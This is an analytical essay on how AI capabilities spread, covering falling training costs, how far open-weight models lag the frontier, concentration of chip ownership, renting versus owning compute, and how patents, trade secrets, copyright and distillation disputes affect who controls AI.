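As chips and methods improve, matching last year's best model gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can afford any given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone, including the richest developer, gets better performance for the same money.

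They write the relation as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into calculations, and f_a converts those calculations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance and raises the performance a given sum can buy.

If the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in three years, which even a small country could afford. But by then the leader could spend $1 billion to get 64 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra chips. The small country could have a model as good as today's best, but the leader would again have one that few others could afford to train.

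Leaders have also been raising their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example, a leader that spent $4 billion after three years would have 256 times the effective compute, but its model would be less than 256 times as useful because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gives almost no advantage on that task and followers can catch up completely.

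The available estimates imply a roughly fourfold fall, but they are very uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that AI chips' calculations per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table combines the chip trend with the eight-month estimate and with each end of that interval.

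| Compute needed halves every | Total cost falls each year by | Cost of matching a $1 billion model after three years | Effective compute the leader's $1 billion then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.6 times | $60 million | 17 times as much |
| 8 months | 4 times | $16 million | 64 times as much |
| 5 months | 7.5 times | $2.4 million | about 420 times as much |

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, but figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allow a rough check on a later model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later and scored higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. A sixfold reduction in that time means that the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. This is about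 Ho and colleagues' middle estimate, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm it.

These averages may overstate the gains for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the improvement up to 2023 came from changes that save more compute in larger training runs. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, the cost for a university to train a small model has fallen much more slowly than the table suggests.

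### How far behind open-weight models are

In the example, a follower with a sixty-fourth of the leader's budget would be three years behind if only falling costs helped it catch up. People who download the best open-weight model are much less than three years behind.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared models on the organisation's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model was clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, up from the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The researchers count an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. If it must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises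 to six months, a larger difference than the increase since the earlier period.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind users are. If a model arrives 64 days behind and stays the best available for 100 days, its users are 114 days behind on average over that period.

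The lag also varies by subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as a Claude model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as one nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

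The gap may not have kept narrowing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, also from July, found that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but completed an average of 17 steps of the same attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later used Epoch's index of cyber ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6-7 months behind the leading models.

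CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported the longest lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields in April 2026 and estimated that it was eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers can't easily tune a model to. Edwards and Emberson also warn that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so their estimate of four months may be too low. A country deciding whether to rely on a downloadable model should probably give the private tests more weight, since its own problems won't be on a public test either.

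But followers' models can be much cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these measurements count from the day a developer releases a leading model, but the developer has usually had the model for some time by then. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, people who rely on open-weight models are seven months behind the company.

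Edwards and Emberson point out that leading developers sometimes don't release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the comparison leaves those models out. If the leaders began to keep their best models for themselves, the measured lag could stay at four months, or even shrink, while the real lag grew.

Followers also delay publishing their models' weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that such delays have generally been getting longer. Developers used to attribute them to safety reviews, but increasingly the reason is commercial. Rival developers may therefore be closer to each other than their published weights suggest, but a town that can only use downloadable models has to wait for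 the weights.

### Papers, people and distillation

General progress in methods doesn't fully explain how quickly followers catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with perhaps eleven times as many calculations, although Epoch calls that estimate speculative. At Ho and colleagues' middle rate of progress, an elevenfold reduction in training calculations should take more than two years. Moonshot may have had unusually good engineers, but it could also learn from its rivals in several ways.

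A follower can read what the leading developers publish, though they now disclose less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek and other open-weight developers still publish many of their methods, so followers can learn from one another.

Followers can also hire the leaders' staff. By 2023, efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, according to Pilz and colleagues. Someone who has worked on a frontier model knows which promising ideas failed, and can save a new employer months of experiments. But this knowledge spreads mostly among companies that can afford to hire them.

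Distillation requires only the outputs of the leader's model, with no help from its staff. In the original version, the student model learns from the teacher model's full list of probabilities. After "The capital of France is", the teacher might give "Paris" 97% and divide the rest among other words, and the student can learn from those small percentages which wrong answers are nearly right. A company copying a rival's model through paid access usually gets only the finished text. It writes many questions, collects the answers, discards those it can identify as wrong, and trains its own model to produce the rest.

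DeepSeek tested the technique on its own models in 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by versions of its large R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47%.

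Collecting the answers is cheap. If each of 800,000 answers were 5,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), they would come to 4 billion tokens. CAISI lists a price of $4.50 per million tokens for one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the answers would cost $18,000. With a teacher model ten times as expensive, they would cost $180,000.

However, a follower can copy only what the leading model's answers show. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their joint tests, but the public versions have them on, so a rival would struggle to collect the answers that best demonstrate hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. That's plausible, but the gap is weak evidence for it, since Moonshot may just have put less work into this skill.

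Leading developers can also hide the reasoning their models write out before answering, which is useful training material. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported in November that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation and that the American government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. It estimated that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine. It noted that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is weak evidence against this forecast, because Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the new restrictions could have much effect.

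### Training over the internet

People who don't own a large data centre can also train a model together by connecting their chips over the internet, but communication is slow. In a data centre, chips exchange results after every training step over very fast links. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

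Newer methods let each site train alone for a number of steps, then send a compressed summary of what changed. A summary a hundredth the size of a full update takes about two minutes to send.

In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described it as the largest model anyone had trained from scratch in this way. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations. That is about a fortieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and about a thousandth of its speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. A larger internet run may have taken place since, but it would have to be far larger to match a frontier model.

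The participants in Covenant-72B also used data-centre chips, so the project doesn't show that households could do the same with home computers. Training over the internet spreads the cost and removes the need for a single owner, but it doesn't reduce the number of calculations. Repeating the Grok 4 run would take about a thousand times as many chip-hours as Covenant-72B used.

### When the same lag means a larger gap

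Buterin pointed out that a constant lag in months can still mean a growing gap in capability if progress accelerates. With a four-month lag, the leader can do about 1.3 times as much as the follower if capability doubles every year, and twice as much if it doubles every four months.

A four-month lead also matters more when the leading model can do more in that time. AISI sees the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. A hostile group with the best model could use the same four months to exploit those flaws. The more flaws its model could find each day, the more damage the group could do before others caught up.

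The number of chips can also affect how fast followers catch up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. They also say the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose one country has 700,000 chips and another has 100,000, and both multiply their stock by 2.5 each year. After two years, they have about 4.4 million and 625,000. The ratio is still seven to one, but the difference has grown from 600,000 chips to 3.75 million.

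Which of these numbers matters depends on what the countries use the chips for. The smaller country can use its additional chips to run more hospitals than before. In a lawsuit or on a stock exchange, the ratio is more important. Pilz and colleagues expect even a slightly better model to bring large rewards when one side can gain only by beating the other. If the countries are competing for something limited, such as sites for power stations, the absolute difference may matter most, because the larger country can use millions of extra chips to claim them first.

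### If open-weight releases stopped

If developers stopped publishing weights, people who relied on earlier downloads would fall further and further behind, though for some purposes this would be tolerable. RedMonk, according to @IT, thinks open-weight models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026, using the closed models of November 2025 as the standard. A town could run its offices on such a model for years, but the town would become harder to defend against attackers using newer models.

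A partial stop seems more likely. Training is expensive, and giving away the weights brings in no money directly. Nvidia can afford to do this because free models help sell its chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less income from other business, although the Chinese state supports them. Some developers have already become less open. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with a closed one, Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor.

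Raschka's figures suggest that without Chinese releases, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The best American open-weight model that day, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Amazon learned from methods that Chinese developers publish, the lag without those developers might have been even longer.

If everyone stopped, followers would have to train their own models. A country with $16 million to spend would have to wait for the cost of a $1 billion model to fall 64-fold, which would take about two to four and a half years at the rates in the table. But those rates depend on new methods continuing to spread. If the leaders kept every new method secret and nobody rediscovered any of them, only cheaper chips would lower the cost, and a 64-fold fall would take twelve years. Countries could shorten the wait by pooling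 their money. Sixteen countries with $16 million each would need only a fourfold fall, which would take one year at the middle rate, or four years from cheaper chips alone.

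## Who owns the computers that run AI

Countries can pool their money to train a model, and anyone can download an open-weight one, but running either takes chips. Two owners of identical weights can therefore have very unequal power if one has far more chips.

### One chip and a million chips

The work an owner gets from AI is roughly

W = N × s × q

where N is the number of copies the owner can run at once, s is the speed of each copy and q is the quality of its work. If everyone ran the same model, q would be the same for all of them. N and s would still depend on how many chips each owner had, and how good the chips were.

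One chip can run many copies of a model. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. calwoo's *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, running a small model with 7 billion parameters. The weights take up 14 gigabytes and the chip reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets at most about 238 tokens a second. The chip does less than 1% of the calculations it could, because it spends nearly all of that time reading from memory. If 50 users send requests together, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

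Suppose a household has one AI chip, a firm has a million, and each chip runs 50 copies of the same open-weight model, with each copy generating 40 tokens a second. The household gets 2,000 tokens a second and the firm gets 2 billion, so the household would need 114 years to generate as many tokens as the firm does in an hour.

Even this favours the household, which may not have 50 tasks for its AI at once. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a software vendor's summary of independent tests, gives 216 tokens a second for one user of a large DeepSeek model. When 64 users shared a system, each got 40 tokens a second, for a total of 2,560, or about twelve times as much. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different hardware, but it shows why a busy data centre gets more out of each chip than a home does. The firm can also spread one copy over several chips to make it faster, or run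 a model too large for the household's chip.

### Who has the chips today

Some firms already have the equivalent of a million H100 chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed at 8-bit calculations with an H100's. This measure is crude because chips with the same top speed can perform very differently in practice.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns the chips, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much the leading AI developers use. The table combines Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025.

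| Company | Owns (H100-equivalents) | Its leading AI developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.6 million (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 1 million (Meta Superintelligence Labs) |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 million |
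| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it uses | 0.6 million |

The top five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of who uses that compute are less certain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among its own researchers, its products and its cloud customers.

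The five developers in the right-hand column together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, while chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Some of the rest had not yet been installed. Others ran search engines, selected advertisements or served cloud customers. A company such as Google could therefore run many more AI workers without buying more chips, though it would have to give up some profitable business.

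Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, about a fifth as much as Google. About 10% has ended up in China. Epoch AI's ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, too few to change China's share much.

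If everyone in the world had an equal share of the 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be one for every 400 people. A country of five million people would have 12,500, and OpenAI used about 140 times that number.

### Nine companies, five companies or three

Other widely quoted figures measure different things. GZERO Media, citing the University of Oxford, reports that nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. The figure comes from *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty", in a Chinese repost) by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who chose nine leading cloud providers to examine. Those nine had about 70% of the global market for public cloud services, which includes ordinary services such as file storage and excludes computers that companies keep for their own use.

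According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine providers offered AI chips at 132 hubs in 33 countries, including 26 hubs in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, so at least 61 American-run hubs were outside the United States. European companies ran only six, although the EU had more hubs than the United States.

These figures count hubs regardless of size. The United States has only a fifth of the hubs but most of the AI compute. The counts are more useful for identifying countries that have no hubs. Brazil was the only country in South America with a hub, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

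Stead and Hobbs give a third figure, saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. By Epoch's estimates, the three own about 11 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 55%, and their share passes two-thirds only when Meta's and Oracle's are both added. The claim may come from an earlier version of Epoch's five-company figure, or from an Oxford Internet Institute estimate that the same three firms hold 70% of the cloud infrastructure market. That market, too, includes much besides AI.

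All these figures show that ownership is highly concentrated, but the number of owners matters to a customer looking for an alternative. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch compiled its data, so a town in a dispute with Amazon could not have rented Meta's chips instead.

### What a home computer can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on standard tests.

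Epoch hadn't updated this estimate by late November 2026, but weaker evidence suggests that home users have fallen further behind the leaders. The largest open-weight models have become too large for home graphics cards. A blog post from May, Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026), ranked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 as the best choice for consumer cards, while Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 was far too big. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi's weights would take up 500 gigabytes, while an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

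Sixteen of the cards could just about hold the weights. They would cost $40,000 at the 2025 price, which is too much for most households but well within a town's budget.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090, a home graphics card, will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself four to seven months behind the frontier in AISI's hacking tests, so the home model would be roughly two years behind, twice the upper end of Epoch's range. Osman advocates local AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. The investor Tunguz says a free Google model that runs on a phone matches GPT-4o, the leading model about 23 months earlier, though he relies partly on a single programming test.

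Home machines have also become more expensive. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips also make most of the ordinary memory in home computers, and AI companies are outbidding home buyers for it. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025, and in December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. A capable home machine therefore probably costs much more than $2,500, especially since that price covers only the card and not the computer around it.

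### Tasks for one copy and tasks for a million

For many of the things a household wants, none of this matters much. The household's main concern is whether its model is good enough. A child learning fractions needs one good tutor, and a firm's million chips wouldn't teach her any better than one chip running that tutor. The same is true for someone asking about a rash or a tenancy agreement. A household robot needs one controller, preferably nearby, so that a slow internet connection doesn't delay it while it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

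Research rewards more copies, up to a point. If a fraction f of a project has to happen in sequence and N copies can share the rest, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

When f is 5%, 64 copies finish a project about 15 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it 20 times as fast, so most of the extra copies are wasted. But a firm with a million chips can run thousands of projects at once, and one of them may eventually produce something valuable. Projects that need laboratory experiments will still have to wait for the results.

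Cyber operations have fewer steps that must happen in sequence, because an attacker can examine thousands of programs at once. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal group could afford one such attack, and an organisation with $10 million could attempt ten thousand on different programs. Defenders can also examine many programs at once to look for flaws first, if they have as many chips.

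Production falls somewhere in between. A town's clinic needs enough copies of an AI to treat its patients and gains little from more, but a manufacturer competing for the world market may want a copy for every robot it can build.

### When better answers take more computing

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Users can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. Both methods use more computation to get better answers, which makes quantity and quality harder to separate in the formula.

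Suppose a model has one chance in a million of solving a hard mathematical problem on each attempt, an attempt takes an hour, and a computer can check the answers. A million attempts give a 63% chance of success. The firm can make them all in an hour with a fiftieth of its chips. The household has the same weights but, running 50 attempts at a time, would need more than two years, so in practice only the firm can use the model to solve the problem.

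This makes training less of a barrier for developers, because a cheaper model that makes more attempts can sometimes match a more expensive one. But it makes running the model more of a barrier, and people who download open weights still face that barrier. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

Falling prices help more people afford to run AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI used similar figures in an exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord, who worries that recent progress depends on ever more inference. As gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) explains, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would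 cost $2,000.

But *The Price of Progress* also found that developers achieved much of the recent progress only with models that cost more to run. The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described for training therefore applies to running models too. Part of the fall in prices also comes from better chips and competition between sellers. Someone with a card at home benefits from more efficient models, but has to buy another card to benefit from better hardware.

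Prices may also stop falling so fast if chips run short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, at 4.6 times in a year. In *The Epoch Brief* in June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, data centre owners will have more say in who gets served.

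### Renting

Most people don't need to own a chip to use one. The cloud company GMI Cloud advertises an H100, which has more than twice as much memory as the 2025 gaming card, for $2 an hour. The price of the card would rent an H100 for 1,250 hours, or over three years at an hour a day. Someone who ran an agent day and night would use up those hours in 52 days and might do better to buy. Some start-ups in Kenya work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

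Renting lets many more people use AI computers than could own them, but the owner can cut them off. Even leading developers accept this risk. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre that Epoch AI lists as belonging to Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so its providers would lose a lot of business by cutting it off, and it has several of them. A town that spends $20,000 a year has much less bargaining power, though it can move its model to another host if the model is open-weight.

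Switching hosting companies doesn't help if the same government can give orders to all of them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment. According to the paper, the American government could use these operators to control chips that have already left the country, which ordinary export controls can't do.

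Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services, promising customers more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these services increase domestic control in some respects, but often rearrange a country's dependence on the provider. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that some governments are insisting on full operational control and sometimes on majority local ownership. GZERO Media cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years.

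Tenants can also lose service by accident. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) describes a failure that caused about $5.4 billion in losses, of which insurers covered roughly $800 million. Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times, but when a few providers serve most of the market, one fault can hit a large share of customers at once.

Owning chips gives more protection against a sudden cut-off than renting them. If a foreign government stops selling chips to a country, the chips already there will keep working for years, whereas a provider can end a rental within a day. A town could own enough chips for its essential services and rent the rest. Fifty Blackwell accelerators, at the $30,000 to $40,000 each that Huang quoted, would cost a town of 20,000 people about $1.75 million, or under $90 a resident, before electricity and staff. Those fifty could hold about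 a dozen copies of a trillion-parameter model, each probably serving dozens of people at once, which would be enough to keep the clinic and the waterworks running during a dispute.

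## Whether patents, trade secrets and copyright keep AI in few hands

A town that owns its chips still needs models and, eventually, robots. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and copying a machine's design is often not much harder, so the leaders may need the law to stop people doing it. Intellectual property rights can make such copying unlawful, but they differ a good deal in what they forbid.

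### What an owner can forbid

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. It applies even to someone who had the same idea independently. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. The law forbids stealing it or breaking a promise to keep it secret, but a rival can legally discover it independently or by buying the product and taking it apart.

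Copyright protects how a program or book is written but not its ideas, so a rival can write a different program that does the same job. Contracts can forbid almost anything, including using a model's answers to train a competing model, but they bind only the people who agree to them.

| Tool | How long it lasts | How the owner loses it | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | About 20 years from the application | Unpaid fees, or a challenger's proof that the idea was old or obvious | Incumbents with thousands of patents, though one good patent can protect a start-up |
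| Trade secret | No fixed term | A leak, publication or general discovery by rivals | Incumbents, until their staff leave |
| Copyright | Usually 95 years from publication for company-owned works in the US | Rarely, before the term ends | Owners of large collections of text, music or code |
| Contract terms | As long as the agreement says | The customer leaves, or a court refuses to enforce them | Whoever sells a service that others can't do without |

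### Chip recipes, CUDA, weights and robots

Chipmakers keep much of their manufacturing process secret, because a patent would publish it and they couldn't easily see whether a rival's fab was infringing. TSMC twice sued SMIC, accusing it of taking process secrets. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million, plus shares, in 2009 after a jury found against it. It stayed in business and now makes Huawei's AI chips. Its main constraint today is that export controls keep it from buying EUV scanners, which don't depend on TSMC's intellectual property.

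Nvidia gives CUDA away, but since 2021 its licence has forbidden users to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to run it on other companies' chips. The clause seems aimed at translators such as ZLUDA, which lets programs written for CUDA run on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. AMD paid for ZLUDA's development and then stopped. The developer published the code in February 2024, took it down that August at AMD's request, and began rewriting it.

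The clause doesn't prevent programmers from adapting their own source code for another chip, and AMD offers free tools to help them do it. A rival might also be able to imitate CUDA's commands, because in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the US Supreme Court allowed Google to copy about 11,500 lines of code that programmers used to call up functions in the Java language. The larger barrier is the software that programmers have spent nearly twenty years writing and tuning for CUDA. Google can do without it and trains its models on its own TPUs. A small developer usually can't, but AI that translates code well would lower this barrier sooner than it would lower the cost of a fab.

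Developers treat model weights as trade secrets too. Copyright may not cover them, because no person writes them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown notices, but people had already made too many copies for the weights to become secret again.

Patents on training methods are hard to enforce because an infringer would use the methods inside its own data centre. Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019, yet OpenAI, Meta and many others have built on the design, and Google hasn't publicly sued them for it. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that handles patents rejected several that merely applied known machine-learning methods to a new kind of data.

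A robot's mechanical design is much easier to see, because any buyer can open the machine. Patents therefore matter more, but they haven't confined walking robots to one supplier. Boston Dynamics put its robot dog Spot on general sale at $74,500, and in 2022 it sued a competitor, Ghost Robotics, over seven patents. A year later the Chinese company Unitree was selling a smaller and less capable robot dog from $1,600. Unitree's designers could draw on years of published university research and a good supply of cheap motors.

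### Secrets that leave with the staff

Trade-secret law is particularly hard to apply to employees who change jobs, because they take what they remember with them. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found no factual claims that OpenAI had induced the theft or that the employees had used the secrets in their new jobs, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

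xAI tried again with an amended complaint and lost on 15 June. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, it still hadn't plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* explains that the dismissal was final, so xAI can't refile the suit.

The case shows how much a company has to know about a rival's conduct before its suit against that rival can get to trial, though it can separately sue an engineer who takes its source code. California, where many leading developers are, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. This helps know-how spread in the way Pilz and colleagues describe, though mostly to companies that can pay for the engineers.

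### Pirated books and small developers

Copyright affects AI mainly through training data. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, which needs no permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated their rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

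Anthropic settled a lawsuit over books used to train Claude for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, and several of their lawsuits continue.

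The settlement equals only about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but a small developer could not have survived it. US law normally allows a successful copyright owner at least $750 per work, or $361 million for 482,000 books.

A lawful route was much cheaper. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup held to be fair use, according to Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). If buying and scanning cost $20 a book, 482,000 books would cost just under $10 million. A careful entrant could raise that much, and could avoid most of the expense by starting from an open-weight model.

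But Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a small company may run out of money before a court decides its case. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that made a legal search tool, in 2020. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A judge rejected its fair-use defence in 2025, and Ross appealed.

### Is distillation theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. One of the main disputes of 2026 was whether doing so breaks the law as well as the contract. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the usual intellectual property rights are poorly suited to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Copyright doesn't protect the developer, because distillation copies none of its code and a model's answers have no human author. The new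 model doesn't necessarily use a patented method either.

Trade-secret law is a little more promising. Ordinary answers aren't secret, because anyone with an account can see them, but a company running thousands of accounts might learn more than a customer is supposed to. Sokhansanj still thought a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts developers had described. He said the claim would be different if distillers had obtained the models' full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI has since said it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it could prove this.

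He considers computer-fraud law the better tool. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms generally hasn't been enough to count as computer fraud, but returning under a false name after the developer has cut off an account might qualify.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of those exchanges, although its models were among China's best. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

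The American government took up the complaint. In July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that an official had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot said the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence.

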